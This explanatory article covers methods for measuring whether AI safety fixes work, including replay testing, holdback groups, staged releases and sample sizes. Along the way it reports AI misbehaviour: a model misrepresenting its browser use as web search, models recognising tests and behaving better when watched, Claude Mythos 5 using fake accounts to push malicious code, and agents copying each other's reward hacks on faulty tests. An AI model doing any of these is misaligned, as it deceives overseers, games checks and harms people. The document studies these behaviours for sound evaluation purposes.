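The company has to rerun the old version too, because an AI system can respond differently to the same input each time. Suppose the company collects 300 tasks in which the old version deleted files, and reruns both versions on them. The old version deletes files in 90 and the new version in 63, so the real reduction is 30 per cent. Comparing the new version's 63 with the original 300 would give a reduction of 79 per cent. That figure is too high because of regression to the mean, since the company picked tasks that had gone wrong and most of them don't go wrong again even with the old version.

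The largest published replay test is OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, which used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. The researchers kept each conversation up to a user's message, had the next model write a new reply, and counted 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After each release, they compared the predicted rates with the rates in real use. Where a rate changed by at least half, replay predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 for a set of deliberately difficult prompts.

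The forecasts of exact rates were less reliable. For the GPT-5.4 model, they were no better overall than assuming that the previous model's rates would continue. The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. Replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues traced most of their largest errors to differences between the replay software and the live product. An evaluator who compared a live rate of 35.2 for an old version with a replayed rate of 1.7 for a new one would measure an apparent improvement of 95 per cent, even if the two versions were identical. Replaying both versions in the same setting removes much of this error.

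Agents are harder to replay because their actions depend on the files and services around them, and a company can't safely run an untested agent on live systems. OpenAI used another model to imitate those systems' responses, with access to a copy of the code as it stood at the time. A third model was asked to tell real runs from imitated ones. When the imitating model had all the added information, the third model mistook the imitated run for the real one 49.5 per cent of the time, close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

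The choice of old version also affects the result. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, argue that companies should publish results for a model with and without its safeguards, because a high refusal rate alone doesn't show how much harm the model could do if someone bypassed them. In early 2025 they found that companies rarely reported both. They add that a "before" version may not exist, because developers often train a model to be useful and to refuse dangerous requests at the same time. When there isn't one, the company has to build a version that never refuses.

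A fix made after an incident should be compared with the version it replaced. Suppose a model with no safeguards would give 100 harmful answers, the old safeguard lets through 20 and the new one 15. The new safeguard cuts harmful answers by 85 per cent compared with no safeguard, but by only 25 per cent compared with the old one.

### Tests that fit the incident too closely

After studying an incident, a developer will naturally write a fix and a test that resemble it. Xiao, Sun and Chen (2026), in *AIR*, describe software that automates writing the fix. When an agent causes an incident, AIR has the agent clean up and then write a rule that blocks similar plans. The researchers ran randomly chosen risky tasks three times, first without rules and then twice with the accumulated rules.

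| Agent | Tasks | Incidents, round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Rules at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 100 | 54 | 6 | 0 | 9 |
| Simulated household robot | 100 | 67 | 5 | 2 | 11 |
| Computer use | 50 | 8 | 1 | 0 | 6 |

Regression to the mean can't explain these falls because the tasks were a random sample, not a selection of failures. A second round without rules would probably have produced about as many incidents as the first. The weakness is that each round used the same tasks, so a rule written after a task went wrong could reduce incidents just by blocking that task when it came up again.

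The number of rules gives some idea of how far they generalise. Nine rules dealt with 54 incidents for the coding agent, so most must have covered several tasks each. But the tasks within each category were very alike, as Xiao and colleagues acknowledge. The computer-use agent needed six rules for eight incidents, which is little evidence that they generalise. When the researchers had a language model write the rules for detecting incidents, some were plainly too narrow. One about metal forks in microwaves, for example, could miss other dangerous objects. A stronger test would be to write the rules from half of the tasks and count incidents in the other half, which would preferably include some kinds of task absent from the first.

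### Users who react and models that recognise tests

In a replay, the user's messages are fixed, but real users react to the chatbot's replies. If a chatbot refuses a request, a determined user will rephrase it. Williams and colleagues found little benefit from simulating several turns of conversation, but they were forecasting ordinary use, not testing a safeguard that people want to bypass.

The recorded conversation can also put the new version in a situation it would not have reached by itself. Anthropic tests its Claude models on real conversations about suicide and self-harm that older models sometimes handled badly, and has the newer model take over partway through. This is a hard test of whether the newer model can recover, but Anthropic acknowledges that it does not measure how that model would have answered from the start.

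A model may also behave better because it suspects a test. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as intended, in 96 per cent of cases (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). A model can consider this without acting differently. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), cheema quotes a narrower figure from Anthropic's own audits. Awareness of a test appeared to shape a real choice in 43 per cent of transcripts, up from 32 to 36 per cent for earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic does not estimate how much this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

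Tests of a fix can mislead if the new version recognises tests more often than the old one. Suppose both versions misbehave in 10 per cent of cases when they don't suspect a test and in 2 per cent when they do. The old version suspects 30 per cent of tests and the new one 90 per cent.

old version: 0.7 × 10% + 0.3 × 2% = 7.6%

new version: 0.1 × 10% + 0.9 × 2% = 2.8%

The fix seems to have cut misbehaviour by 63 per cent, but in real use it has done nothing. This could easily happen, because the training used as a fix can make a model more alert to tests. The talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* reports that some alignment training at least doubled test awareness in OpenAI's older o3 model.

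In July 2026, during one of AISI's hacking tests, Claude Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code past a real developer who had no part in the test. Newer models later behaved better, but AISI and Anthropic disagree on whether this was because of better training or because the models recognized the test, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

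AISI researchers also reran the evaluation in simulated copies. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. They recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model suspects a simulation, but giving good behaviour under the same suspicion much less weight.

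Tests are harder for a model to recognise when they replay real conversations. OpenAI asked GPT-5.2 to sort transcripts, and the model classified as tests 5.1 per cent of replayed conversations, 5.4 per cent of real ones and at least 98.9 per cent of conventional tests. Outside evaluators cannot see private conversations, but they can replay public ones. Using 100,000 public conversations, most of them several years old, Williams and colleagues correctly predicted which of two models would do better about 64 per cent of the time.

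### Running a safeguard silently

Before a safeguard starts blocking requests, a company can run it on live traffic and only record what it would have blocked. This shows how often the safeguard would act on users' real tasks, and how often it would be wrong.

Suppose the deletion safeguard runs silently for a typical month and flags 10,000 deletions. Reviewers find that 140 of these were wrong, out of 200 wrong deletions that month. The safeguard would have caught 70 per cent of the wrong deletions, but 9,860 of its 10,000 alarms would have interrupted legitimate work. A test using only past incidents would not have revealed these false alarms.

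The 60 wrong deletions it missed are much harder to find because they are spread over nearly 10 million tasks. A random check of 100,000 tasks would find fewer than one on average. The company has to find them in some other way, such as through user complaints or a second detector, and the 70 per cent figure is only as reliable as that source.

A safeguard that catches 70 per cent of deletions may prevent fewer than that. Once it starts blocking, the agent may find another command that deletes the same file, and users who see too many warnings may approve them all. If half of the blocked deletions happen anyway, the reduction is 35 per cent. Silent running can't measure this effect, because the agent and users don't yet have any blocks or warnings to react to.

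### Holding the fix back at random

To include those reactions, the company needs a holdback group of accounts chosen at random to receive the safeguard later than the others. It then compares wrong deletions per million tasks in the two groups over the same weeks. A temporary spike in wrong deletions should affect both groups alike, as with the council's random draw among its car parks.

Comparing groups at the same time is especially useful for AI products because their behaviour changes over time. Williams and colleagues found that, for the median kind of misbehaviour, rates varied more within a single ChatGPT release than between successive releases. OpenAI changed its instructions to the models during this period, which may explain some of the variation.

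Holdback groups can fail in several ways. If the company counts deletions using the safeguard's own log, it will see more of them among the accounts that have the safeguard, so it has to run the same separate detector in both groups. If users can switch the safeguard off, the company should still count everyone in the group they were assigned to, because those who keep it on may already be more careful. One person with two accounts may also be in both groups.

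### Releasing in stages

Many companies already release software in stages, by region or by account, to limit the damage if something goes wrong. Users still waiting for the release can serve as the comparison, as the unconverted streets did in Leeds.

Change.org, a petition website, gave users in the United States, Britain and Canada full access to an AI writing tool in October 2023, and users in Australia eleven weeks later. Corpus, Gilbert and colleagues (2026) used Australia as the comparison in a difference-in-differences analysis, *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes*. The tool made the median petition 54 words (49 per cent) longer but did not make petitions more successful. The share that got a comment within 30 days fell by an estimated 2.5 percentage points, with an interval from a 6.4-point fall to a 1.3-point rise.

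A company could evaluate a safeguard in the same way, although the writing tool was not a safety measure. Corpus and colleagues measured the effect of having access to the tool, whether or not people used it. This avoids comparing people who chose to use AI with people who did not. They estimate that the tool wrote over half of the petitions by people with access, so the effect on those who used it may have been larger than the effect of access.

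A comparison with only one country is fragile. Australia held a national referendum on 14 October 2023, which may well have changed what people petitioned about and how often others responded. Earlier trends in the four countries were parallel, but that does not rule out an effect of the referendum. An additional analysis using New Zealand and India gave consistent results, which makes it less likely that events in Australia alone explain the finding.

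Change.org probably had better data than the researchers. It had tested the tool on some of its users for 26 weeks before the full launch, but Corpus and colleagues had to leave those weeks out because they did not know which users had access. If the company chose those users at random and kept the list, it could have compared thousands of accounts instead of four countries. A company that must release by region should at least randomize the order, because starting with the worst-hit region would reintroduce the problem of regression to the mean.

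### When the groups affect each other

All of these comparisons assume that a fix in one group does not change what happens in the other. If it does, economists and statisticians call the effect interference. Displacement between products is one form of interference, which also arises when AI agents read one another's work.

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes experiments in which agents had to solve programming problems that included a faulty test, which they could pass only by cheating. For one model, GPT-4.1, adding one teammate's accepted cheat to the shared record raised the share of agents that cheated from 9 to 86 per cent. In networks of 256 agents, 44 per cent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest.

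Suppose a company puts a fix in half of the agents in every team. Without the fix, 6 per cent of agents would cheat unprompted, and with it 3 per cent would. Copying then adds 0.8 percentage points to each of these rates for every point of cheating in the whole team.

| Who has the fix | Agents without it who cheat | Agents with it who cheat |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 30% | – |
| Half of every team | 24% | 21% |
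| Everybody | – | 15% |

Giving everybody the fix would halve cheating, from 30 to 15 per cent. But within the mixed teams the fix seems to reduce it by only an eighth, from 24 per cent among agents without the fix to 21 per cent among those with it. Agents with the fix copy cheats from those without it, while those without it cheat less because they have more honest teammates.

The remedy is to randomly assign the fix to whole teams that share no records, but that leaves far fewer independent units. Vaid's study had 3,072 agents but only 12 networks, so it had little power to show whether the shape of the network mattered. A company should therefore first check whether its agents copy each other at all. Claude Opus 5.5 had 84 chances to copy an accepted cheat and never did, and none of the 3,055 agents working on a second problem in the networks cheated. The fix may also need to remove existing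 examples of cheating, not just block new ones. After an AI reviewer had rejected nearly every cheat, 59 of the 172 agents that could still see one in the record cheated too.

### How many incidents a test needs

With two random groups, an evaluator needs only two counts, x incidents without the fix and y with it. As with the relative effect, the logarithm of their ratio has a variance of 1/x + 1/y. The true effect has to be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 standard errors from zero to give an 80 per cent chance of a statistically significant result.

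The logarithm of 0.7 is −0.357, so to detect a 30 per cent reduction the standard error can be at most 0.357 ÷ 2.8 = 0.127, which makes the variance 0.0162. If both groups do the same amount of work, y is 0.7x:

1/x + 1/(0.7x) = 2.43/x = 0.0162, so x = 150 and y = 105

If exposure is equal in the two periods, a before-and-after comparison needs about 255 incidents, 150 before the measure and 105 after. Adding a comparison area brings in two more counts and raises the total to about 1,010. Randomly assigned groups need only about a quarter of that total.

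The table shows how long the test of the deletion safeguard would take at 200 wrong deletions a month.

| True reduction | Incidents needed without the fix | With it | Months if half of accounts wait | Months if a tenth wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,493 | 1,343 | 15 | 40 |
| 30% | 150 | 105 | 1.5 | 3.6 |
| 50% | 49 | 25 | 0.5 | 1 |

The two middle columns assume groups of equal size, and all the figures assume Poisson variation. If a few accounts have many deletions each and the variance is twice the mean, every figure doubles. A robotaxi company with one or two incidents a week would need years to detect a 30 per cent reduction.

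A company may find no incidents after a fix. If each use has a probability p of an incident, the chance of none in n uses is (1 − p)ⁿ. This drops to 5 per cent when p is about 3/n, so zero incidents in n uses rules out only rates above roughly 3/n. After 50,000 tasks without a wrong deletion, the rate could still be 60 per million, three times what it was before the fix. The company would need 150,000 such tasks to show that the rate was below the old 20 per million, and 1.5 million to show a 90 per cent reduction. If its detector finds only half of the incidents, it needs twice as many tasks.

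AIR, for example, raised no false alarms in 85 safe tasks, which is consistent with a false-alarm rate of up to about 3.5 per cent. That limit may be too low, because the agents failed to complete 32 of the tasks for other reasons, which may have given the rules fewer chances to raise a false alarm.

### Whether it is fair to make people wait

A holdback group leaves some people exposed to a harm that the company thinks it can reduce. Suppose the deletion safeguard works as hoped, and half of the accounts go without it until that half has had 150 wrong deletions. The safeguard would have prevented about 45 of them. Holding back a tenth of the accounts instead would take more than twice as long to give a similarly precise estimate, but would reduce the number of preventable deletions to about 21.

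Those numbers may be acceptable when the failure affects files that users can restore from a backup. They would not be acceptable when an AI encourages people to commit suicide, or when cars drive past school buses and endanger children who never agreed to the risk. In those cases the company should release the fix to everyone as fast as it safely can and rely on replay tests. Even where a comparison would be acceptable, replay tests may be enough if engineers have found the faulty code.

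The case for making some users wait for a fix is strongest when nobody knows whether it works or what else it will do. AIR's checks made safe tasks take about 40 per cent longer, and a safeguard that stops legitimate deletions could harm users more than the fault did. Wilder and Zhou (2025), in *Fostering the Ecosystem of AI for Social Impact*, argue that because field experiments directly affect the people in them, researchers owe it to those people to design and analyse the experiments seriously. By that standard, the hardest holdback group to defend is one too small to show whether the fix works.

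Staged release removes much of the objection to withholding a fix from some users, because everyone gets the fix and a random draw decides only who gets it first. Few companies can update every user in an hour, so some users have to wait anyway. The company can also shorten the wait if the early results are very good.

A developer that wants the option of ending the comparison early needs a rule for when to stop. If it tests the results ten times as they come in and stops as soon as p falls below 0.05, a useless fix will pass about one time in five. If it instead takes only one early look, halfway through, and stops for success only if p is below 0.005, the error rate stays close to 5 per cent.

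### What to fix before release

The company should write its plan down, date it and lodge it with someone outside the company before it sees any results. For the deletion safeguard, the plan could fit on a page. Corpus and colleagues registered their main analysis this way. Williams and colleagues registered their hypotheses and froze their forecasts before looking at the outcomes for GPT-5.4, although the forecasts included a method change made after the model's release.

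| Item | Entry for the deletion safeguard |
|---|---|
| Trigger | 300 wrong deletions last month, against a usual 200. Attach the previous 12 monthly counts and the date of the decision. |
| Outcome | Deletions that the user did not ask for, found by the existing detector, which stays unchanged. Reviewers confirm each one without knowing the group. |
| Exposure | Tasks completed in each group, from the same logs. |
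| Comparison | Half of all accounts, drawn at random, get the safeguard later. Accounts that share files or agents stay together. The old and new versions also run on the same random sample of past tasks. |
| Window | Seven weeks from the day the safeguard is installed, or fourteen if earlier counts show a variance twice the mean. Then everyone gets it, unless it has failed. |
| Analysis | Ratio of wrong deletions per million tasks, with a 95 per cent interval that allows for repeated incidents in one account or team. Everyone counts in the group they were drawn into. Publish the result whatever it is. |
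| Stopping rule | One look halfway. Release to everyone if p is below 0.005 in the safeguard's favour. Withdraw it if wrong deletions rise by the same standard, or if it blocks more than one legitimate task in 1,000. |
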